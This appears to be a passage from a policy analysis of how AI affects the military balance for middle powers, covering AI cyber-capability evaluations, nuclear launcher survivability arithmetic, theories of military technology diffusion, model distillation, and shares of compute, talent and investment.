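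Those totals probably exaggerate the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but the discrepancy comes from Anthropic's own ledger.

Finding more security flaws may not make a defender safer if it can't repair them any faster. If an organisation finds 100 flaws a month and repairs 40, its backlog grows by 60 a month. With a better AI model that finds 200 a month, the backlog grows by 160. The organisation knows about more of its weaknesses but still repairs only 40 a month, and an enemy with a similar AI model can find the same flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model of the backlog, in which overloaded staff also get worse at deciding what to fix first.

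Discovery can also become the slowest step. In a numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), this happens when AI greatly speeds up patching, and the number of successful exploits then grows without bound. Both papers are theoretical, but in both, a defender gains little from speeding up a step that was not the slowest.

This is fairly good news for a middle power, which can hire engineers and replace old systems without owning a frontier laboratory. But Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that hospitals and utilities have to run all day, so installing every patch would disrupt them. The same must be true of a warship on patrol. They also note that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which makes it too expensive for many of the organisations that most need protection.

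States can also lose access to foreign models. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US order barred foreign nationals from using them, as Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reported. The European Union's July cyber plan still relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

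Experts disagree about whether cyber defenders can keep up with attackers who use AI. Tuncdogan expects the danger to be greatest in the transition, before defenders adapt. When easy hacking tools spread in the 2000s, defenders soon began using them to test their own systems, and the tools became standard for everyone. A writer in *War on the Rocks*, an American defence publication, argues instead that defensive AI cannot close the gap in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open, but adds that critical industries need proof that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers do not.

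Tuncdogan's precedent is reassuring only if the tools stop improving long enough for defenders to catch up. If a much better model arrives every few months, the transition may never end for a slow defender.

### The Five Eyes warning and current measurements

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, jointly predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, use AI for defence and replace unsupported software. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) observed that the statement gave few details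 and mostly repeated standard advice.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes better evidence. It gives models security tasks and compares them by how long a human expert would need for the hardest ones they can reliably complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, this time was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated that it was doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

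AISI also builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them unaided. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a network with weak defences. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network, where the designers had left no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and time of about 15 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results, but a government that controlled such a model might. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change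 in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The leader's advantage in cyber lasts about as long as it takes others to get a comparable model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that this gap has broadly held, since the Chinese model, released in October, matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. A state with enough computing power can therefore search its own systems for vulnerabilities, without foreign permission, using a model roughly as capable as the leader's was five months earlier. However, these gaps are measured between releases, so a government that can use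 a model before its release has a longer lead.

Cyber attacks have so far done limited damage in war. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, a Russian attack disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces used, but Ukraine kept fighting. Human teams prepared those attacks, and an attacker running hundreds of capable AI models at once might hit far more targets on the same day. A state that is behind in cyber capability is therefore likely to suffer most in the opening days of a war, when it is trying to mobilise, although judging by past attacks, this weakness alone would not make it lose.

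### How AI could expose nuclear forces

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. States protect these weapons mainly by hiding them in submarines or on trucks that move around, and by putting them in hardened silos and tunnels.

Better sensing makes hidden nuclear weapons easier to find. A satellite passes over a given road only now and then, so a mobile missile launcher can move between passes. More satellites and drones shorten the gaps, radar works through cloud and at night, and software can compare millions of images and follow a vehicle from one to the next. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's argument that growing accuracy and transparency make arsenals less likely to survive an attack. They think robotics and AI could let an attacker track a rival's weapons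 in real time and strike them quickly.

Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves travel poorly through seawater. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and AI could help them pick out a submarine from the noise of the sea. Some analysts expect networks of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft to do the listening. A detection is soon out of date, because a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres a day later, an area larger than Greece. The searcher has to follow the submarine continuously or find it again just before striking.

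*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that autonomous weapons could attack the command system. Missiles that survive are of little use if nobody can order their launch. A state with a cyber lead might also disrupt launch orders without destroying any missiles.

### Twenty launchers

Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. On average two launchers survive, and the attacker faces about an 88% chance that at least one is left to retaliate.

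A small arsenal is more exposed, as the same calculation shows for other numbers.

| Launchers | Average survivors at 0.9 | Chance of losing all at 0.9 | Chance of losing all at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 37% |

A nuclear force's chance of surviving an attack depends on the number of separate places the attacker has to hit, rather than on its number of warheads. Britain and France each have four missile submarines and keep at least one at sea. Those in port are easy targets, so when tensions are low the surviving force may be a single submarine. It is very hard to find, but an attacker that did find it would not need to find any others.

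These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. That is doubtful, because the launchers probably share routes, camouflage and communications. If the attacker's methods instead have an even chance of working very well, destroying each launcher with probability 0.99, or less well, with probability 0.81, two launchers still survive on average, but the chance of losing all 20 rises from 12% to about 42%. A laggard should therefore worry most about a single discovery that would expose its whole force, such as a break-in to the network that tracks its launchers. Keeping several kinds of weapon gives partial protection.

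The probability of 0.9 combines finding a launcher with destroying it, and AI matters mostly for finding it. If the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each launcher, its chance of destroying all 20 is at most 36%, however many missiles it fires. If it finds every launcher and fires two missiles at each, and each missile has an independent 95% chance of destroying its target, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 95%. When the attacker can already find most launchers, small improvements in sensing could therefore make a large difference.

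The defender has cheap ways to reduce the attacker's chance of destroying its launchers. Suppose it adds 80 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the 20 real launchers, and the attacker has enough missiles for only half of the 100 objects. The chance of losing any one launcher falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and 11 survive on average. Tunnels make a near miss harmless. In 1991 the coalition searched for Iraq's Scud launchers and could not confirm a single kill from the air, which is a reason not to assume a high chance of destroying each launcher to begin with, although sensors have improved enormously since then. Missile defences help the attacker. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker can shoot down half of those that survive, its chance of escaping retaliation in the first example rises from 12% to 36%.

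Even a 36% chance of success would be far too low for an attacker that could lose a capital city. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation, so it would have to rely on an untested estimate of its chance of success.

On this evidence, present-day AI probably does not put a well-hidden arsenal at risk of a successful first strike, but the fear of such a strike can still do harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that states which doubt their weapons would survive may become quick to fire in a crisis, and that automatic launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. North Korea has already moved partway in this direction with a 2022 nuclear law that calls for an immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system.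 South Korea is ahead of North Korea and plans pre-emptive strikes on its missiles, so its lead exposes its own cities to the risk of a hasty or automatic nuclear launch.

### The claim of a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could defeat even nuclear deterrents depends on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that is far better than humans at almost every mental task. Superintelligence is expected to come from AI that helps build better AI, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the use of AI coding agents for AI engineering may already be an early stage of this process.

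*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true. It argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence assumes superintelligence would meet these conditions, but it does not argue that the assumption is correct.

1. Military capability must leap very quickly. If it rises gradually, other states can develop their own systems and keep up.
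2. The new capability must defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

The leader must also get there without interference, since a rival that sees the danger early may try to sabotage the project.

The first condition matters so much because the same lag in months leaves a laggard further behind when capability grows faster. If capability doubles every d months and the laggard is L months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(L/d) times the laggard's. With a lag of five months and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio is about 2.1. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would give a ratio of 32. However, AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, and nobody knows how to convert that into military strength.

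*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a one-year lag would equal ten years of progress at the ordinary rate. Sceptics reply that even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production before they become equipment. Panag thinks India already trails China by about ten years in conventional forces. Even so, India's nuclear weapons give China a strong reason not to threaten India's survival.

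The argument therefore depends mostly on the second condition. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 20 launchers, an attacker would need about a 99.7% chance of destroying each one, and would have to deal with any submarines at the same time. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such an attack and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to carry the leading state's methods abroad before it can use them. These are reasons for doubt rather than proof, because no one knows what sensors a much more capable designer would invent.

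Katzke and Futerman compare the gradual development of superintelligence to the Industrial Revolution, when technologies spread through many economies and the first state to develop them did not gain complete dominance. But only states with the laboratories, data centres and chip plants could run their own superintelligence projects, which in practice means the United States and perhaps China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, regards superintelligence as "not a given", but warns that if AI starts to improve itself while development stays enormously expensive, middle powers will never catch up.

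Gradual progress in military AI is much more reassuring for China than for a middle power, which would have to keep up with technology that others had built. Britain, France and India could tolerate a long lag if their nuclear weapons stayed hidden. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on an American promise of protection, while Ukraine has neither. A rival's lead could therefore be very dangerous for these two countries even if it were far from decisive against a nuclear power.

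## Why followers catch up with some technologies and not others

South Korea and Ukraine therefore have the most reason to care how long a rival's lead lasts. Past leads have varied in length. Germany matched Britain's best battleship within about five years, while China was still struggling to match an American stealth fighter after twenty.

Michael Horowitz thinks the speed of catching up depends on how much a technology costs and how much it disrupts the armed force that adopts it. Andrea and Mauro Gilli think it depends mostly on how complex the technology is. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that for technologies as broad as electricity, it depends on the civilian industry behind the armed force. These views lead to quite different expectations about AI.

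### Cost and disruption

In Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, adoption capacity is the money and organisational flexibility a military needs to use an innovation. The financial side covers unit cost and whether the technology has civilian buyers. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* uses railways as its example of fast diffusion. Merchants wanted quick freight, so companies built dense networks in many countries, and no army could keep an advantage from railways alone. Far fewer companies have a reason to learn how to make stealth technology, because it has no civilian market.

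On the organisational side, Horowitz asks whether an innovation threatens a force's idea of its main job or the standing of the people who run it. An air force led by fighter pilots can easily accept software that labels drone video, because it doesn't threaten the pilots' jobs or status, but would find it harder to accept swarms that replace piloted jets. Horowitz therefore expects innovations that improve existing work to favour established powers, and disruptive ones to give others a chance to overtake them.

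The standard case is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented but treated as support for its battleships. Even navies that knew how carriers should be used struggled to use them that way, because launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet takes long practice. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. The Chinese navy was only starting to become competent in 2018, after two decades of work on carrier operations.

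Attachment to battleships was probably one of several reasons Britain fell behind in carrier aviation. The United States and Japan faced the Pacific, where carriers were far more useful than in the North Sea. And for most of the years between the world wars, the Royal Air Force, not the navy, controlled Britain's carrier aircraft.

Horowitz also expects older organisations to find change harder. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing*, objected that the research behind this claim concerned larger organisations, not older ones. The difference matters to a middle power such as Britain, whose army is very old but fairly small and so should adapt more easily if the obstacle is size rather than age.

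In 2018, Horowitz set out two possibilities for AI. If the useful algorithms come from commercial research, they will spread quickly and nobody will lead for long. If they come from secret military research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the first states to have them will keep an advantage. Horowitz's later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* predicted that most military uses would be commercial in origin and spread fast. It added that merely knowing that a rival's algorithm can do a task helps others build one. The exceptions would be specialised systems, such as software that helps commanders manage a complex battle, because they have few civilian equivalents.

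Horowitz's exception now looks smaller, because Claude, the model that ranked targets inside Maven in the war on Iran, came from a company that also sells to banks and software firms. Part of the exception still applies, because Maven itself is a proprietary product with privileged access to military data.

### Complexity and the limits of imitation

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that latecomers in weapons technology had an advantage a century ago but have since largely lost it. Many scholars have assumed that latecomers still benefit, because they can skip the leader's research costs and avoid its mistakes. But a copier needs laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers to make use of foreign designs, and the know-how must reach it before the weapon is obsolete. Rising complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

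A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of potential problems grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs of parts, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs don't interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. On one American aircraft, three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch were enough to spoil its stealth.

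Much of the knowledge needed to solve such problems is tacit, meaning that people have it from experience and cannot fully write it down, so stolen blueprints leave it out. Blueprints may also be out of date or omit the production steps for certain materials, as Mauro Gilli explained to Gady (2019) in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States made a material for nuclear warheads in the 1980s, but when it later needed more, it had few records and most of the staff had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

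#### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines and ignored intelligence about the new design. Yet within three to five years Germany had comparable ships, partly because its steel and chemical companies could turn to naval work. German 6-inch armour stopped shells about as well as British 8-inch plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot almost equally well: 2.3% of German shells hit, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

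China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with much more help. Between 2007 and 2011 its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and received years of technical help from Russia and Israel. The fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior to the American F-22, with a less stealthy shape and weak engines, even though China had spent some $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. Copying did not save time either, since both fighters took about 20 years to develop.

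Political scientist Robert Farley objected to Gilli and Gilli's choice of cases in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He pointed out that Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Guided munitions would be a closer modern parallel, and China has mastered those better than stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the rise in complexity matters more than differences in the type of innovation. That may be so, but their two cases cannot show it, because the battleship and the fighter differ in both complexity and type of innovation.

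Horowitz raised a related doubt in 2018, when he called stealth an outlier, harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries. He and Shahryar Pasandideh then challenged the thesis in *International Security*, the journal that had published it, and the exchange appears in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019). If stealth is an outlier, the thesis applies fully only to a small group of weapons. Gilli and Gilli can answer that China was unusually well placed to copy, with money, spies and foreign partners. They add in the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that a Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, yet no other country had matched American stealth aircraft by 2019.

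Events since 2019 have weakened the thesis without refuting it. China now fits the J-20 with Chinese engines and has built more of them than the United States built F-22s. It also has a second stealth fighter, the J-35, which its newest carrier launched by electromagnetic catapult in 2025, and it has flown at least two tailless designs for the next generation. Outsiders cannot say with confidence how visible these aircraft are to radar. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, and a programme of more than 25 years fits that claim. But readers who took the 2019 article as a promise of lasting American superiority would have been too confident.

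MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies among the limits of this approach.

Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded and that simple countermeasures severely limited drones. The war in Ukraine soon proved him wrong. His argument that complex technologies are harder to copy holds up better, since the drones that spread fastest were small and simple.

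The thesis is less discouraging for a state that wants only parity, because Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can cancel the benefit of a rival's innovation. They think a state needs to match the leader's platforms to project power far from home. South Korea and Ukraine do not need to project power that far to survive.

They expected AI to make imitation even harder, because autonomous systems add more software and integration. They also argued that machine learning could only complement the intuition of human designers. The second claim was reasonable in 2019 but is much less convincing now, because AI does much more of the writing and testing of software.

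### The industry behind the armed force

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) objects to treating AI like an aircraft carrier or a fighter jet, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which needs many other changes before it brings large gains. For example, factory owners saved very little energy when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which took until the 1920s, about 40 years after the main inventions.

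Ding and Dafoe expect military effects to follow the same pattern, spreading over many uses and arriving slowly. They expect some of the effects to be indirect, because the technology also raises factory output. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with much of the growth in wartime production.

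From this they derive the industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Most of the engineers, suppliers and improvements come from civilian industry, and the armed forces need them for every application at once. The hypothesis contradicts the idea that commercial technologies level the balance of power, because buying a product such as a dynamo is not enough to electrify an army.

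#### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Their evidence comes from Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia pioneered some uses of electricity. It made advanced electric mines, and in 1904 it jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Its armed forces paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical company and few technicians, and it imported critical parts that it could not replace when war cut off the supply. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

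At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians sent marching orders by radio without properly encrypting them, and the Germans listened in and captured about 100,000 men. Britain, meanwhile, broke German codes and tracked German submarines by their radio signals.

Russia's poverty and badly run forces do not alone explain its lag, because they should have held back its submarines too, and there it was much closer to Britain. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and its best designs matched foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe chose submarines for comparison because they appeared in the same period and disrupted naval warfare at least as much, but had few other uses.

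The comparison is clever but not decisive. A submarine fleet needs a few hundred specialists, while an army of millions needs signallers in every division, so the size of the task may explain the difference as much as the breadth of the technology does. Russian submarines also depended on German engines, which suggests that narrow technologies need an industrial base too. Sending orders unencrypted may reflect poor training as much as weak industry. Ding and Dafoe themselves caution against generalising from a single case.

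Ding developed the argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which is about economic rather than military competition. He examines three industrial revolutions and concludes that states rose by spreading a general-purpose technology widely, not by dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers and gained more from new machinery. Ding thinks China today is much better at producing inventions than at spreading them through its economy, so he expects it to gain less from AI than its leading laboratories would suggest. A general-purpose technology is easiest to recognise after it has spread, which makes the theory less reliable for forecasting than for explaining the past.

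In their 2021 paper, Ding and Dafoe predict that a wide base of competent engineers will matter more for AI than star researchers. India has millions of software workers but no frontier laboratory, so by this measure it is better placed than a ranking of models would suggest. Ding and Dafoe also expect AI's largest military effects to take decades, perhaps until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Maven, which began in 2017, has spread faster than military radio did, but they would measure progress by broad changes in how forces work rather than by numbers of users. They also allow that adoption in general may be speeding up.

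### How models spread

Models spread faster than any other layer of the AI stack. Anyone can make a perfect copy of an open-weight model, and running it requires none of the tacit knowledge that went into training it, so the argument about screws and turbine blades barely applies here.

Followers can also use distillation to learn from models whose parameters they cannot download. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and records the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than learning the same patterns from raw data.

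In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) considers distillation a major reason why American export controls on chips have not preserved a large lead in models. One of Elbaum's examples is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built in 2023 for about $600, compared with roughly $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison overstates the savings from distillation, because the researchers started from Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 therefore excludes the cost of developing those two models.

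A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can seem to have learned more than it has. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that were rare in their training examples. Later attempts went better. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made several small models much stronger at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly written-out reasoning from its R1 model.

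Distillation can help a follower stay within a few months of the leader, but it cannot put the follower ahead by itself, because it trains a model on the outputs of one that already exists. If the leader keeps its best model private, followers cannot distil it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only downloadable models on cyber tasks. It is probably a fair estimate for the best downloadable models in general, most of which are Chinese, though the lag may be longer for skills that nobody has tested as carefully.

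Leaderboards suggest an even smaller gap. Elbaum cites Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, which put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In 2023 the difference was 17%. Top scores are around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which under Arena's scoring system means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But most of these votes concern everyday questions, which both models may answer well, so they are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks.

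### What spreads more slowly

Chips fit the complexity argument far better than AI models do. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, each with more than 100,000 parts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, which produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, because the team relied on people who already had the tacit knowledge and still faced years of trial and error.

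A follower that cannot make a tool may still be able to buy it, as their own account of Soviet submarines suggests. The Soviet Union learned from spies how the US Navy made quiet propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to copy them. In the early 1980s it bought suitable machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, with controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg.

Downloaded models do not come with military data. Horowitz argued that China's vast records on its own population would not help much to train algorithms for war, whereas decades of American operations should yield relevant data. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but a state that has not fought recently will find it hard to know whether its simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

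Integration, the work of connecting a model to sensors, weapons and procedures, probably accounts for most of the delay. Suppose the leader takes 12 months to integrate a new model into its forces, while the laggard gets an equal model five months later and takes 36 months to integrate it. The laggard would finish 29 months after the leader, and would still finish 24 months after if it had received the model at the same time as the leader. Coding agents may shorten this work for everyone, but they cannot run exercises with real troops or persuade commanders to change how their headquarters work.

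A state that has fallen behind can often copy an AI model in time, but usually not the chip industry. The theories differ most on integration, where evidence is scarcest.

| Theory | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity | Forces with the same open model differ mainly in how readily they change jobs, units and promotions | Rigid forces gain as much as flexible ones |
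| Limits of imitation | States with equal models still need decades to match the leader's AI-run aircraft or battle networks | A follower matches a complex system within about five years, as Germany did |
| Industrial dependency | Gains rise with the number of AI engineers in the civilian economy and appear in many uses at once | A state with little AI industry gains across the board |

The United States has money, experience and industry, so its case cannot show which of them matters most. States that have one advantage without the others are more informative. South Korea has a strong electronics industry, so if its forces gain little from AI, organisation is the likelier obstacle. Ukraine's forces, by contrast, have had to adapt quickly, but the country depends heavily on foreign chips and models. If Ukraine learns to use AI as well in logistics, maintenance and planning as it does in drones,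 the industrial dependency hypothesis will look doubtful. If its success stays confined to drones, it will resemble Russia's success with electric mines.

Pakistan's performance in May 2025 is hard to explain with two of the theories. Pakistan has a smaller industrial base than India, yet its air network worked better on the first night. It bought much of that network from China, so it did not have to imitate it or build an industry to support it. Ding and Dafoe could fairly answer that one good air network is not a general transformation, and that data links are not AI. But a middle power facing a war in the next few years may care more about having one system that works than about a general transformation.

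## The industrial and economic limits on middle powers

Pakistan could buy a working air network from China, but most middle powers want many systems and some control over them. For that they need chips, electricity, engineers, money, factories, and armed forces that can use the systems. A government can buy some of these within a year, but others take a decade however much it spends.

### What the 90% and 70% figures count

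Winter-Levy and Leicht wrote in *The AI Divide* (2026) that the United States and China control 90% of global computing power and employ 70% of the world's top machine learning researchers. Other writers, including Gupta, have repeated both figures. The figures probably come from two older datasets that each measured something narrower.

The 90% figure matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. It also recorded where the machines were located, although many serve customers in other countries through the cloud. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

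Later counts give the two countries a smaller combined share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022, including those China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead and leaves out smuggled ones.

| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
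| AI computing power since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| AI computing power at the end of 2025, by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 24% |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold the 71% in the last row. Other American firms hold part of the remaining 24%. The 18% in the row above includes data centres that American companies own abroad, such as the Amazon sites that Iran struck in the Gulf. So "90%" is probably a little high as a measure of where the machines are, and it doesn't measure who controls them.

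China's own share is small, yet its models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average, so a state can evidently stay fairly close with a fraction of the leader's compute. But China's fraction is still a large amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its AI computing power. That implies a total of about two million, some 50 times the 38,000 chips in India's national AI programme.

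The 70% probably comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, defined top researchers as people with a paper at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Its charts show 42% of them in the United States and 28% in China. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the sample was 867 authors from 186 papers, some of them still students, and the margin of error was 7%. The sample excludes engineers who build systems without publishing, and they include most of the people an army needs to connect a model to its radars.

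The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* gives a newer split, with about 37% of top researchers at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. The two countries' combined share is still close to 70%, but on this count China has overtaken the United States. Other countries have the remaining 30% or so, a larger share than they have of compute, and their researchers who work abroad can move home.

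Few top Indian AI researchers have stayed to work in India. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* reported that in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 12% of the elite group had taken their first degree in India but almost none worked there. MacroPolo found that by 2022 about a fifth of top Indian researchers were staying. The trend is encouraging, but the Indian sample was small, so its margin of error was larger.

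### Investment and electricity

Private investment is even more lopsided than computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate of almost $286 billion for the United States in 2025, against $12.4 billion for China. The Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Chinese government spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology at about $900 billion over a decade. Comparing private investment alone therefore understates China's lead over Britain in AI, since China's $9.3 billion in 2024 was only about twice Britain's $4.5 billion.

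Analysts expect five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. That is more than twice what China spent on its armed forces in 2024 and about eight times what India spent. The European Union's current plan for very large AI data centres totals about 30 billion euros, and it hopes private investors will supply two-thirds of that.

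Electricity constrains some middle powers much more than others. Epoch AI lists a planned South Korean data centre that could draw 3 gigawatts. At full power it would use about 26 terawatt-hours a year, or more than 4% of the country's electricity. A 1-gigawatt site that the Indian conglomerate Reliance plans in Gujarat would use less than 0.5% of India's. France exported about 90 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, about ten times what a 1-gigawatt site would use in a year. Britain and Germany are worse placed because, as Winter-Levy and Leicht point out, they combine high energy prices with local opposition to big projects. National totals can mislead, since a data centre needs all its power in one place, and a new high-voltage line can take longer to build than the data centre.

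### Why fixed costs hurt smaller states

Training a model costs the same whether the army that uses it has 100,000 soldiers or a million. The same is true of labelling images of enemy vehicles, writing the software that links the model to sensors, and testing the whole system. A larger force can spread these fixed costs over more units.

Suppose two states each want an AI-guided drone that costs F to develop and then c per copy. A state that spends a share s of its defence budget B on the project gets N drones, where

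N = (sB − F) / c

Suppose the leader has a budget of $300 billion and the laggard has $75 billion, a gap slightly wider than the one between China and India. Both spend 4% of their budgets on the project, and each copy costs $10,000.

| Fixed cost | Leader's drones | Laggard's drones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | 4 to 1 |
| $1 billion | 1,100,000 | 200,000 | 5.5 to 1 |
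| $2 billion | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |
| $3 billion | 900,000 | 0 | – |

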